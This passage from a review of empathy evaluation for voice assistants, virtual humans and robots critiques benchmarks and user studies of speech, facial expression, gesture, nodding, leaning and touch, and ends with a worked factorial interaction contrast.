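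Covo-Audio scored 8.82 out of 10 for its replies, but 6.64 for perceiving the user's state and 5.02 for working out what the user needed. A warm, general response can evidently earn a good score without much understanding of the user. Such a response might suit someone who is openly sad, but a user who is hiding distress would need the agent to notice it.

EchoChat, a model Wang and colleagues trained themselves, had the best overall results and scored 7.36 on the conflicting items. Part of its lead may come from familiarity with the test. Its training data included the same kinds of conflicting and neutral remarks as the test, and GPT-5.1 wrote both the reasoning in that data and the first draft of the benchmark's reference notes. Three people with backgrounds in psychology revised those notes, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

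The AI judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.83 for the replies and 0.88 for perception. This is better evidence for automatic scoring than EchoMind provides, but the judges, models and criteria were different. The reply score also combines content and voice, so its high correlation could come mostly from agreement about content.

Qwen3-Omni's results vary widely between tests. It passed 40 per cent of the time in *VocalBench-zh*, but EchoEval's AI judge gave its voice 4.80 out of 5. On VStyle, another test that Wang and colleagues used, it scored between 4.95 and 5.00 for each of four emotions. The human raters in Dindar and colleagues' study gave it 3.32. The tests differ in language, material and scoring, so none of these figures measures the model's vocal empathy in general. The VStyle scores are also too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones, as EchoChat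 scored between 4.96 and 5.00.

### Newer models and text-only scores

Alibaba Group (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, reported results from September 2026 for more recent voice assistants. Its empathy tests gave the models spoken input but scored only the text of their replies:

| Model | EchoMind | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic single turns | Real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 3.20 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 3.54 |
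| SeedDuplex | 3.70 | 4.86 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0 | 3.70 | 4.73 | 4.86 | 4.37 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1 | 4.03 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.74 |

An AI judge gave all the scores, which are out of 5. The last three columns come from Alibaba's own Chinese test sets. Qwen-Audio-3.1 scores near the maximum on the synthetic sets, so those sets can no longer measure progress. The real recordings separate the models more clearly.

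Each figure is the average of four ratings: how well the reply fits the context, how natural it is, how informal it is and how well it uses the information in the user's voice. Only the last depends directly on listening to the voice. A model that scored 4.7 on the other three and 2 on that one would still average just over 4, close to Qwen-Audio-3.1's result on EchoMind. Without separate scores, we can't tell whether newer models have become better at using the information in the user's voice.

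These figures also can't be compared with the original EchoMind results, because Alibaba used a different AI judge and told every model to play a highly empathetic character. GPT-4o-Audio's four scores in the original study average 4.17, but the fact that this is higher than Qwen-Audio-3.1's 4.03 doesn't show that the older model is better. No judge heard the replies, so the scores don't show whether any of the newer assistants sounds empathic.

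### Pauses, interruptions and delay

Most of these tests use a single recording and a single reply. In a real conversation, the assistant also has to decide when to speak. A user who is trying not to cry may stop halfway through a sentence. An assistant that mistakes the pause for the end of the user's turn will interrupt, which could make the user feel unheard even if the reply is kind.

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* also reports results from Full-Duplex-Bench, which tests assistants that can listen and speak at the same time:

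| Measure | GPT-Realtime-2 | SeedDuplex | Qwen-Audio-3.0 | Qwen-Audio-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts speaking during a user's pause | 3.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Delay before replying | 1.80 s | 1.84 s | 1.54 s | 1.92 s |
| Time to stop when interrupted | 0.38 s | 1.42 s | 1.04 s | 1.12 s |
| Responds to background speech | 72% | 61% | 73% | 13% |

Qwen-Audio-3.1 interrupted users' pauses about half as often as the previous version, but took 0.38 seconds longer to reply. Waiting longer is one way to avoid interrupting, but the older version would have scored better on a test of speed alone. GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest scores in Alibaba's empathy tests, but it was the least likely to interrupt a pause and the quickest to stop when the user spoke over it. A test of the text alone would not measure either of those strengths.

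The assistant must also distinguish an interruption from a backchannel, a short sound such as "mm-hm" that shows someone is listening. If the user murmurs "yeah" while the assistant is comforting them, the assistant should usually keep talking. Qwen-Audio-3.1 kept talking after backchannels 97 per cent of the time.

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviews research up to October 2026. Of the 91 evaluations in its main comparison, 52 measured timing, but only 24 of those 52 used real human speech. Synthetic speech may contain fewer of the hesitations and broken sentences that make an upset user hard to follow.

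In some of the tests in the review, the right timing depends on context. One, ECHO, keeps the user's overlapping words the same but changes what came before, so that the assistant should stop in one case and continue in the other. The assistant gets credit only if it does both. Another, TACT, compares an assistant's timing with the range of gaps that people leave in conversation, and doesn't treat every silence or overlap as a mistake.

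These tests measure whether the timing is appropriate, not how empathic it makes the assistant seem. A two-second delay might seem thoughtful after news of a death but unenthusiastic after news of a new job. Testers could play the same spoken reply after different delays, following both good and bad news, and ask listeners how well the assistant seemed to understand the speaker. They should also have people talk to the assistant themselves, since a delay may feel longer to someone waiting for comfort than to an observer.

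## Testing empathy in facial expression

A voice assistant usually waits for its turn to speak, but a virtual human's face can respond while the user is still talking. If the user's mouth trembles as they say "I'm fine, it's only a job", the virtual human can look worried before it speaks. Whether that makes it seem more empathic depends partly on what controls its face. Some agents react to the user's expression, while others only match their facial expression to their own words.

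### How software moves a face

Many systems describe expressions with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which numbers the visible movements of the face, called action units. Action unit 1 raises the inner ends of the eyebrows, 4 lowers the brows and 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. *Mapping the emotional face* found that the mouth mattered most for recognising happiness, raised upper eyelids for fear and tightened eyelids for anger, while people tended to rely on the brows for sadness.

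An animated face makes these movements with blendshapes. Each blendshape stores one change to the face, such as a raised mouth corner, and a weight from 0 to 1 sets how much of the change to apply. For every point on the face, the software calculates:

position = neutral position + (*w*₁ × *d*₁) + (*w*₂ × *d*₂) + …

Each *w* is a weight, and each *d* is how far that blendshape moves the point at full strength. If a full smile lifts the corner of the mouth by 10 millimetres, a weight of 0.3 lifts it by 3 millimetres.

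To choose the weights, a system can first estimate an emotion's valence (pleasantness) and arousal (energy). Park, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction*, had a language model rate the agent's own replies on both, from −1 to 1. A condolence might get a valence of −0.8, which their scale defines as sadness, so the face would look sad. In *Mind Companion* (2026), software instead infers the expression from the pitch, energy and rhythm of the agent's synthetic voice.

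Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, used only high and low values, which gave four possible states:

| User's valence | User's arousal | Agent's expression |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | High | Strong happiness |
| Pleasant | Low | Slight happiness |
| Unpleasant | High | Anger or fear |
| Unpleasant | Low | Sadness |

This mapping can't distinguish an angry user from a frightened one, because both emotions are unpleasant and high in energy. The agent's angry and frightened faces also looked very similar, so a frightened user could easily have thought the agent was angry.

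### Mirroring an emotion or showing concern

An agent can mirror the emotion it detects in the user or show concern for the user's trouble. When the user is sad, the two look similar. According to *The Nonverbal Communication of Positive Emotions*, people show compassion with some of the facial features of sadness while leaning forward, and viewers often mistake it for sadness. A test with only sad users therefore can't show whether mirroring or concern makes an agent seem empathic.

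Angry and frightened users provide a better test. If the user is furious with their employer, a mirroring agent lowers its brows and tightens its eyelids. The user may feel that the agent is on their side or think it is angry with them. If the user is afraid of losing their home, a mirroring agent looks scared too, which could suggest that the situation is as bad as they feared. A concerned agent would look attentive and troubled in both cases. People should rate the mirroring agent as more empathic if perceived empathy depends on matching the user's emotion, and the concerned agent as more empathic if it depends on showing care.

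Research on people gives some reason to expect concern to work better for anger. *Emotional Mimicry in Social Context* argues that people copy an emotion when they see it as friendly and when copying it would bring them closer. Sadness usually meets both conditions because it is an appeal for help. *Infant Emotional Mimicry of Strangers* found that parents who described themselves as more empathic copied strangers' sad faces more, but found no such link for happy or angry faces. Whether people copy anger depends more on the situation. In *I looked at you, you looked at me, I smiled at you*, people copied expressions less when the person making them wore sunglasses, and the reduction was greater for anger than for happiness or sadness.

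Concern is harder to animate than anger, because researchers don't agree on what it looks like. *Clients' Facial Expressions of Self-Compassion, Self-Criticism, and Self-Protection in Emotion-Focused Therapy Videos* describes two studies of people's faces as they watched videos that evoked compassion. The findings were broadly similar for the upper face but differed for the mouth. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), a psychotherapy app, an avatar of the user as a child mirrors the user's emotion, while the therapist avatar responds calmly to negative emotions.

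*Improving counseling effectiveness with virtual counselors through nonverbal compassion* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested a virtual counsellor on 40 people, who each described something a relative or close friend had done that still made them angry. For half, the counsellor frowned at the upsetting parts, nodded and made regular eye contact. For the other half, it made random expressions, didn't hold eye contact and hardly nodded. A hidden experimenter operated both versions, which used the same recorded voice. The responsive counsellor scored 5.05 out of 7 for empathy and the other 2.60. Afterwards, people's anger averaged 35 out of 100 with the responsive counsellor and 55 with the other.

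Both differences are large, but random expressions and poor eye contact would make almost any listener seem uninterested, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Choi and colleagues also changed three behaviours at once, although eight participants mentioned the counsellor's expressions as a reason they felt understood, which suggests that the face contributed. But a frown can look like either shared anger or concern, and the experiment doesn't show which one people were responding to.

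### A virtual counsellor that watched the user's face

Park and colleagues varied only a virtual human's facial expressions. Seventy university students and staff each talked to it for 15 minutes about their worries over romantic relationships. Its face stayed neutral for 23 people and matched the sentiment of its own words for another 24. For the remaining 23, its expression also depended on the user's face, which a program called EmoNet analysed from live video. A language model produced supportive replies for all three groups. Park and colleagues say they kept the content and structure of the dialogue constant, although live conversations can't have been identical word for word.

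Participants then rated 16 statements from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Video-driven face against neutral | Dialogue-driven face against neutral | Video-driven against dialogue-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.10) | Higher (p < 0.10) |
| Cognitive empathy | No significant difference (p = 0.111) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Natural facial movement | Higher (p < 0.05) | No significant difference | None reported |
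| Appropriate expression | Higher (p < 0.10) | Higher (p < 0.10) | None reported |

Park and colleagues conclude that facial expressions mainly influence affective empathy, while cognitive empathy may depend more on the words. Lim and Yalçin reach a similar conclusion from Yalçın and DiPaola's work, in which facial expressions alone were enough to convey affective empathy.

However, it is unclear what Park and colleagues' "affective empathy" rating measured. They describe it as covering intimacy, liking and emotional connection, and their questionnaire includes the statements "I felt a sense of intimacy with the virtual human", "I found the virtual human appealing" and "I felt empathy toward the virtual human". A user could agree with all three without thinking that the agent understood or cared about them. The last statement measures the user's empathy toward the agent, which Broadbent,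 Yang and colleagues (2026) studied deliberately in *Virtual humans' facial expressions, gestures, and voices impact user empathy*.

The results chart labels the same measure "perceived emotional similarity". That label fits only one of the 16 statements, "I felt that the virtual human experienced emotions similar to mine." If the result comes from that statement, it is closer to perceived empathy but also less surprising. The video-driven agent mirrored users' expressions, so its users had more reason to say that it shared their emotions. The result would then show that people noticed the mirroring rather than that they felt better understood.

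The results at p < 0.10 also miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if the faces made no difference, testing 16 statements at the 0.10 level would produce one or two such results by chance. One of these results is the only evidence that watching the user raised affective empathy more than a dialogue-driven face did. The difference between the video-driven face and the neutral one is much more convincing, but it doesn't show whether the agent needed to see the user.

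The result for cognitive empathy doesn't rule out an effect of the face. Park and colleagues chose their sample size to detect what they call a medium effect, but the value they used (0.4) is conventionally a large one. The study could easily have missed a smaller improvement in how well people felt understood.

### Seeing a face and showing one

An agent can see the user's face without having a face of its own. In the webcam experiment, Schmidmaier and colleagues gave a text chatbot descriptions of users' expressions. Together with Park and colleagues' study, it covers most of the possible combinations:

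| Agent | Sees the user's face | Shows expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot without the user's expressions | No | No |
| Text chatbot with the user's expressions | Yes | No |
| Virtual human with a neutral face | No | No |
| Virtual human with a dialogue-driven face | No | Yes |
| Virtual human with a video-driven face | Yes | Yes |

When the chatbot could see the user, it used more words about seeing and fewer that expressed certainty or all-or-nothing thinking. It also used less emotional language, especially about negative emotions. But seeing the user didn't clearly make the chatbot seem more empathic, judging by its PETS scores.

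The chatbot may have become less emotional because people often look blank when they type. In the typical conversation where it used the camera, the software detected a neutral expression in 88 to 100 per cent of the images. The chatbot was instructed to respond to both the message and the face, so its reply could be less suitable if someone typed that they were devastated while looking calmly at the keyboard.

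The chatbot may also have misread many expressions. Before the experiment, Schmidmaier and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, the model that interpreted the faces. It identified 84 per cent of expressions in single photographs but only 36 to 44 per cent in sequences of video frames, and the chatbot relied on four-second sequences. Replacing each photograph with 52 blendshape scores, which would better protect users' privacy, reduced accuracy to 30 per cent. They didn't check the model's accuracy during the conversations. A more accurate model might have produced a clearer benefit.

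The results suggest that an agent's own facial expressions affect ratings more than its ability to detect the user's, but the two studies used different agents, tasks and questionnaires. A direct test would compare Park and colleagues' three versions with a virtual human that detects the user's facial expressions and adapts its words but keeps its own face neutral. This would show whether the benefit came from detecting the user's expressions or from displaying its own.

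### Reading emotion from the body

Saffaryazdi and colleagues tried to detect emotions that might not appear on the face. Twenty-three people talked about emotional pictures with a digital human while sensors recorded their brain activity, pulse and skin conductance. Every five seconds, software estimated each person's valence and arousal from the previous 20 seconds of data, and the digital human changed its expression to match. In a neutral version, it showed no expression while listening.

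People rated the mirroring version higher for overall empathy, identifying their feelings and reflecting them, though the average ratings were moderate. The higher ratings can't be attributed to the face alone, because the mirroring version also chose sympathetic replies to suit the detected emotion, while the neutral version gave neutral ones.

The software correctly classified users' arousal as high or low 69 per cent of the time, and their valence only 57 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would have identified the right one of the four states about 40 per cent of the time. The digital human must often have displayed an emotion that the user didn't report feeling.

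When people felt negative emotions, they rated the mirroring version lower for empathy and for the appropriateness and timing of its expressions. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised or expressed these emotions poorly, or that mirroring sadness, fear and anger may be wrong in itself. They propose trying neutral or concerned faces instead. A simpler possibility is that people in a good mood give higher ratings. The analysis of mood covered only the mirroring version, so it doesn't show whether the neutral version's ratings also fell when people felt bad.

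Skin conductance rose more with the mirroring version, which the researchers interpret as a sign of engagement. The rise could also have reflected unease, since some participants said they felt nervous or found empathy from a machine "weird".

### Copying expressions at the right moment

In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from having an AI counsellor mirror the user. Twenty people talked in virtual reality to four versions of the counsellor. Two versions copied the user's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, and two did not. In each pair, one version used emotionally attuned language and the other used neutral language. Attuned language raised the empathy score by about 7 points on average, from 44 to 51 (p = 0.013). Mirroring raised it by about 3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.273).

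The counsellor could mirror only what users did, and some users hardly moved. Among the women, ratings were higher in conversations with more mirroring (a correlation of 0.53), but this came from only 16 conversations with eight women. It is also unclear whether mirroring raised the ratings, because a user who was enjoying the conversation would probably smile more and give the counsellor more to copy. In *Empathy in Virtual Agents* (2024), people showed more facial expressions when an agent mirrored them, so mirroring can also give an agent more to mirror.

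Mirroring may have had little effect because the counsellor copied expressions too late, after about two to four seconds. In *Time to Smile*, Kroczek and Mühlberger (2023) asked 40 people to smile or frown at a virtual human, which returned the same expression after a varying delay. Sensors on the participants' faces recorded when their muscles moved. Participants felt most strongly that the virtual human was reacting to them when it returned a smile after about 0.71 seconds or a frown after about 0.75 seconds. Very fast responses and slow ones seemed less related to their own expression. In real conversations, people typically return a genuine smile after 0.78 seconds, according to an earlier study the paper cites.

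Kroczek and Mühlberger measured responsiveness, not empathy. A user may clearly recognize an angry face that appears 0.75 seconds after their frown as a response and still not welcome it. But the results suggest that a tester who finds no benefit from mirroring should check the delay before blaming the expression. Delay is a bigger problem for the digital human with body sensors, which updated every five seconds and used data up to 20 seconds old. That might be fast enough to follow a user's general mood, but it is too slow to return a smile.

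Newer tests check timing automatically. *GLARE* (2026) introduces measures of whether a computer-generated listener reacts and how closely its timing matches a human listener's, based on 64,557 reactions in recorded conversations. These measures could penalise a well-timed nod that the human listener did not make. In *ECHO* (2026), which describes a system for generating faces, 25 people also rated how emotionally appropriate the faces were in 50 videos. Such ratings can identify a well-timed smile that doesn't suit the situation.

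### Stronger, weaker and still faces

Evidence about intensity is more limited, because none of these experiments varied the strength of an expression on its own. Saffaryazdi and colleagues' digital human could smile strongly or slightly, but it could not vary the strength of its sad expression. People rated its expressions as less appropriate when their own emotions were calmer. The digital human may have overreacted to mild feelings, or the software may have been worse at detecting them.

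Blendshapes make it easy to test whether people judge the intensity of an expression by the situation. The virtual human could respond to news of a missed bus, a lost job and a death with the same concerned face, shown each time at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If people do judge intensity by the situation, the best-rated weight should rise with the seriousness of the news. If they prefer the same weight each time, they are probably judging how natural the face looks.

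People generally prefer a listener whose face moves. In *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026), 100 people watched pairs of characters perform scenes from films such as *Titanic* and rated the quality of the interaction. The scenes scored between 6.4 and 7.2 when only the speaker's face moved, and about 0.7 to 1.9 points higher when the listener's face also reacted. These ratings don't show whether the listener seemed more empathic.

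This preference makes a motionless face a poor baseline. Listening to someone's relationship problems without moving your face can seem cold, so Park and colleagues' neutral agent may have scored lower because it was motionless rather than because it lacked empathy. A fairer control would replay expressions from another user's conversation, so that the face moved just as much and as naturally but didn't respond to the current user. If the responsive face still scored higher, the difference would have to come from its responding to the user.

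### Faces that look almost human

A more realistic face can be less likeable. The uncanny valley is the idea that people like artificial characters more as they become more humanlike, until they look almost human and start to seem eerie. In *Emotional Empathy and Facial Mimicry of Avatar Faces*, Saquinaula, Juarez and colleagues showed people human faces and animated faces of varying realism. People felt worse about the animated faces the more realistic they were. The study measured people's empathy toward the characters, so it doesn't show that the realistic ones seemed less empathic. *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception*, however, cites an earlier study in which people rated realistic avatars more positively than abstract ones.

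Movement can also make a face eerie. Gomez and colleagues found no difference in eeriness between the counsellors that mirrored and those that didn't (p = 0.86), but one participant called the counsellor's first head movement "a bit eerie" and "contrived". Another found the lack of movement in a version without mirroring "off-putting". The counsellor was a fairly simple cartoon-like character, and the same movements might be more disturbing on a face that looked almost human.

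Testers can separate the effects of a face's appearance from those of its movement by applying the same sequence of blendshape weights to a cartoon face and a realistic one, with the same voice and words. People would then rate how eerie each face looked and how well the agent seemed to understand the user. If the realistic face scored higher for eeriness and lower for understanding, its appearance would be the likely cause, and changing the agent's expressions might not help.

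## Testing empathy in gesture and posture

A virtual human can respond to a user with its body as well as its face. When the user says "I'm fine, it's only a job" in a shaking voice, the virtual human can nod, lean forward or let its hands go still. People tend to see a forward lean as attentive, open arms as friendly, and large, quick gestures as energetic. Scores on the body-only clips in the MiniPONS show that people can read some of this without seeing a face or hearing a voice.

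Body language strongly affects how empathic doctors seem. In *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, doctors received an average empathy rating of 3.29 when their nonverbal behavior was empathic, compared with 1.86 when it was unempathic. A single robot movement is harder to interpret. In *Communicative Efficiency of Single vs. Multi-Axis Robot Neck Motion* (2026), 17 people watched a robot move its neck. They usually understood a plain side-to-side turn as "no", but about a third of their answers across all the movements were "nothing" or "something else".

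There is much less evidence on whether gesture and posture make an agent seem empathic than on whether text or voice does. Most researchers who test gestures study how an agent moves while talking, and ask whether the movement looks human and suits the speech.

### How software generates gestures

Early systems used rules to choose gestures. Newer ones learn from motion capture, which records how people's joints move as they talk. They take speech as audio, text or both, sometimes with an emotion label, and produce a series of joint angles that animate the body.

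The same sentence can go with many gestures. The virtual human might say "It sounds as though it mattered to you" with an open palm, a small hand movement on "mattered" or no gesture. Many recent systems therefore generate gestures with diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into one plausible movement. One of these systems, AMUSE, separates the content, emotion and style of speech. A designer can use it to combine the content of one recording with the emotion of another, for example to give a neutral sentence sad gestures.

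### The GENEA challenges

The GENEA challenges, which began in 2020, compare gesture systems from different research teams using the same speech and the same animated character. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 submitted systems, two baseline systems and motion capture of real people. The character had no mouth and no moving eyes, so raters had to judge its body.

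In the first test, 200 people watched silent clips and rated how humanlike the movement was on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Two systems' ratings came close to those of the real people.

The second test measured whether the gestures suited the speech. In 2020 the organisers had simply asked people to rate this, which worked poorly. *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022) explains that the organisers had included real people's movements paired with the wrong speech. They expected these mismatched movements to come last, but they came second, ahead of every artificial system. This looks like a halo effect from the natural movement.

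The organisers now use a mismatching test. Raters see two clips with the same speech and with movement from the same system, but in one clip the system generated the movement for different speech. Raters choose the clip in which the movement fits the speech better, and their answers give a score from −2 to 2, where 0 is chance. In 2023, real people's movements scored 0.81 and the best system scored 0.39. Most of the other systems scored between about 0.10 and 0.27.

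A third test, with 423 people, is more relevant to empathy because the character is listening. Raters saw the character with a conversation partner and chose between movement generated for that partner and movement generated for somebody else. The best system scored only 0.09. The system that was best at matching its own speech scored −0.09, slightly worse than chance, so a system that gestures well while talking may still respond poorly to a partner. Real people's movements scored 0.63, but the comparison isn't fair because the mismatched human movements also didn't fit the character's own speech.

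Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, improved the mismatching test by keeping the movement the same and changing the speech. Since both clips look identical, raters can't choose one because its movement is more attractive. The researchers also had people compare silent clips from different systems, and turned the results into ratings like those of chess players:

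chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

The supplement to the conference version, *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026), gives updated results based on 20,000 votes. Three of the eight sources of movement show how far apart they are:

| Source of movement | Realism rating | Fit with speech (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 1118 | 0.74 |
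| Seamless | 1112 | 0.75 |
| AMUSE | 818 | 0.52 |

According to the formula, people would prefer AMUSE to motion capture about 15 per cent of the time. AMUSE's gestures also suited randomly chosen speech almost as well as the speech they were generated for. Seamless, a newer model, was the first system to match the motion capture on both tests. The motion capture contains some errors, so matching it doesn't mean the gestures are perfect.

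### Why these tests don't measure empathy

A virtual human could pass both of the main tests while being unkind, because neither test includes a user whose feelings it could understand or misunderstand. Suppose a user's voice is shaking and the character replies, "Great, glad that's sorted", with a cheerful sweep of the hand on "great". The gesture looks human and fits the words, but the response ignores the user's distress.

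The listening test includes another person, but raters only say which movement is "better suited for the interaction". They could judge a nod suitable whether the other person is giving directions to the station or describing a bereavement, so their choice doesn't show whether they see the movement as empathic.

Behaviour that suits many situations also doesn't raise a system's score in a mismatching test. Nagy and colleagues point out that a system whose movements fitted any speech would score at about chance. That result makes sense for a test of how specific gestures are, but it could be misleading about empathy. A steady forward lean might comfort almost any upset user, so raters would have no reason to prefer the version made for one user over one made for another.

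Newer evaluations haven't filled this gap. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026), 101 people rated gestures for qualities such as human-likeness, variety, timing and how well they matched the content of the speech, but not for empathy. According to the 2026 supplement, researchers still need a reliable way to test whether gestures fit the emotion of the speech, but such a test would measure only emotional expression, not perceived empathy.

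### Natural and synthetic gestures in virtual reality

Du, Keegan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetically Expressive*, asked about empathy directly. They had 219 people watch a virtual human give three one-minute monologues, one positive, one neutral and one negative; 105 watched in virtual reality and 114 on a computer screen. The gestures came from either motion capture or AMUSE, and the voice was either a human recording or synthetic speech from ElevenLabs. Each person saw only one of the four combinations. The face only blinked and moved its lips, so viewers had to rely on the words, voice and body.

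The combination made a significant difference to cognitive empathy:

| Gestures | Voice | Cognitive empathy compared with the fully synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Higher (p < 0.01) |
| Synthetic | Natural | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| Natural | Synthetic | No significant difference reported |

It made no significant difference to affective empathy or to compassionate empathy, which involves wanting to help.

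Du and colleagues conclude that one natural cue, either voice or gesture, is enough to increase empathy, but their cognitive empathy results support this only for voice. Viewers thought natural gestures matched a synthetic voice better than AMUSE's gestures matched either voice, so they had noticed the gestures, but the better gestures did not clearly increase empathy.

The voice result may partly reflect the software setup. The researchers gave AMUSE an emotion to express but used ElevenLabs with its default settings and no control over emotional tone. A more expressive synthetic voice might have done better. AMUSE also did badly in Nagy and colleagues' tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a stronger gesture system could achieve.

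People in virtual reality reported more of all three kinds of empathy than people at a screen, but for cognitive and compassionate empathy the difference appeared only with the positive and neutral monologues. Du and colleagues suggest that scores for the negative monologue were already too high to rise much. The natural and synthetic versions also differed more in virtual reality, both in how humanlike the character seemed and in how well its voice and gestures seemed to match.

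The effect of virtual reality is hard to separate from other differences between the two groups. The researchers recruited the virtual-reality group through a university and supervised them in a laboratory. The screen group came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and took part on their own computers. The character also turned to follow the viewer's head in virtual reality, but faced a fixed direction in the screen version. People in the virtual-reality group may have felt more empathy because the character seemed to be looking at them.

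A more basic limit is that the questionnaire measured viewers' empathy toward the agent, not how empathic the agent seemed. "Cognitive empathy" here means how well viewers felt they understood the virtual human, which was giving a monologue and so had nobody to understand. A natural voice may make an agent easier to understand without making it seem more empathic.

### Nodding

To measure perceived empathy, researchers need an agent that responds to somebody. Very few have changed only the agent's nods, posture or touch and then asked how empathic it seemed. Experiments on nodding (60 people), leaning (181) and touch (16) had 257 participants in total, while Rubin and colleagues' studies of text replies had 6,282.

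The clearest result is for nodding. Kato, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Generation of Listener Nodding via Prediction of Kinematic Parameters*, built a model that listens to a conversation and predicts when a listener would nod. It also predicts the size, speed and number of nods, and whether the head first moves up. They played recorded conversations to five versions of an animated listener, and 60 people in Japan rated videos of the results from 1 to 7:

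| Listener's nods | Appears to understand | Appears to empathise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| Identical, at random times | 4.23 | 4.08 |
| Identical, at predicted times | 4.72 | 4.51 |
| Randomly varied, at predicted times | 5.43 | 5.44 |
| Predicted form, at predicted times | 5.45 | 5.49 |

Most of the increase in empathy ratings came from nodding at all, though good timing and variety also helped. A listener that nodded at random times still scored 4.08 for empathy. Matching the form of each nod to the conversation made no measurable difference compared with varying it at random. The ratings therefore depended more on whether the listener looked lively and attentive than on whether its nods showed understanding.

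The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because everyone saw all five versions and the one that didn't nod would have made the others look better. In Yalçın and DiPaola's experiment, by contrast, the agent that only nodded got the lowest empathy rating, because the other two also moved their faces. Kato and colleagues add that observers watching recordings may miss subtle differences that a speaker would notice, and propose comparing the versions in face-to-face conversations.

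*Real-time Generation of Various Types of Nodding for Avatar Attentive Listening System* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, compared nods with short sounds such as "mm-hm". In it, 45 people rated a listening avatar's attentiveness at 4.08 when it only made sounds, 4.76 when it only nodded and 5.34 when it did both. Nods alone were no better than sounds alone at encouraging the speaker to continue. The study didn't measure perceived empathy. Choi and colleagues did, but their virtual counsellor frowned and made eye contact as well as nodding.

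### Leaning forward

A forward lean had less effect on ratings. In *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors* (Johanson, Ahn and colleagues, 2019), 181 people talked to Nao, a small humanoid robot playing a medical receptionist. In one of four groups, the robot leaned forward about 20 degrees whenever the person spoke. Its average empathy score was 44.23, compared with 41.95 for a robot that stayed upright, but the four groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.13).

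The difference between the leaning and upright robots is about a third of a standard deviation. With roughly 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The robot also had little chance to seem empathic, because people followed a script to check in for an appointment and collect a prescription. Leaning might matter more to someone describing a frightening diagnosis.

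People did behave differently with the leaning robot. They looked at it for 79 per cent of the conversation, compared with 69 per cent for the upright one, and 31 of 46 people leaned towards it, compared with 8 of 43 in the upright group. This suggests that people in the leaning group were more engaged, but a robot that moves whenever someone speaks may attract attention without seeming to understand them.

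### Touch

*Implementation and Evaluation of a Grip Behavior Model to Express Emotions* (Shiomi, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested touch with ERICA, an android that looks like a woman. Sixteen people watched heartwarming and frightening videos beside ERICA while it rested its hand on theirs. During each video, it gripped their hand for several seconds. It said nothing and kept a neutral face, so the grip was its only emotional signal.

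The researchers compared a version that tended to grip before the climax of the video with one that tended to grip after it. People found the earlier grip more natural for both kinds of video. They also answered separate questions about their sympathy for ERICA and its apparent sympathy for them, but timing had no significant effect on either.

The experiment had only 16 participants, so this result doesn't rule out a modest effect. It also had no version without touch, so it can't show whether the grip itself made ERICA seem more empathic. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, 24 people described a robot's touch as unexpected but warm, pleasant and appropriate, which doesn't necessarily mean they found it empathic.

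Shiomi and colleagues also asked which emotions people perceived from ERICA. For the heartwarming videos, nearly everyone chose happiness and sadness, and the totals were identical for the two timings. But people had just watched the same videos as ERICA, so they could have inferred the emotions from the videos rather than from the grip of the hand.

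## Testing several channels together

How people perceive a virtual human's words, voice, face or gestures depends on the other channels, so a developer who tests each channel separately and combines the best versions might still get a disappointing result. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications* (2025), the researchers suspected that one virtual child's highly expressive voice seemed out of place whenever the face didn't match its expressiveness, though the same voice might have done best in a test of voices alone. Dubiel (2025), in *Synthetic speech and affective experience in virtual reality*, likewise warns that a synthetic voice may not suit the avatar's appearance.

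For the same reason, testers can't add up scores from separate tests. Some channels overlap. A nod and a murmured "mm-hm" both show that the agent is listening, so using both may add little. Other channels change each other's meaning. If a user's voice is shaking and the agent replies "Great, glad that's sorted", a warm tone might make the remark kinder or make the agent seem more oblivious. The speech benchmarks with conflicting cues test whether an agent can interpret such cues in a user, but the agent's own cues can conflict too.

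### The interaction contrast

To find out how two channels combine, researchers use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the versions they are interested in. Suppose a voice assistant answers "I'm fine, it's only a job" with either warm or cold words, in either a warm or a flat voice. Four groups of listeners each hear one combination and rate its empathy from 1 to 7. These are invented averages:

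| | Warm voice | Flat voice |
|---|---|---|
| Warm words | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Cold words | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Each average can be written as *M* with two digits. The first digit is 1 for warm words and 0 for cold words, and the second is 1 for a warm voice and 0 for a flat one. The interaction contrast is:

(M11 − M10) − (M01 − M00) = (5.6 − 4.1) − (3.4 − 3.1) = 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2

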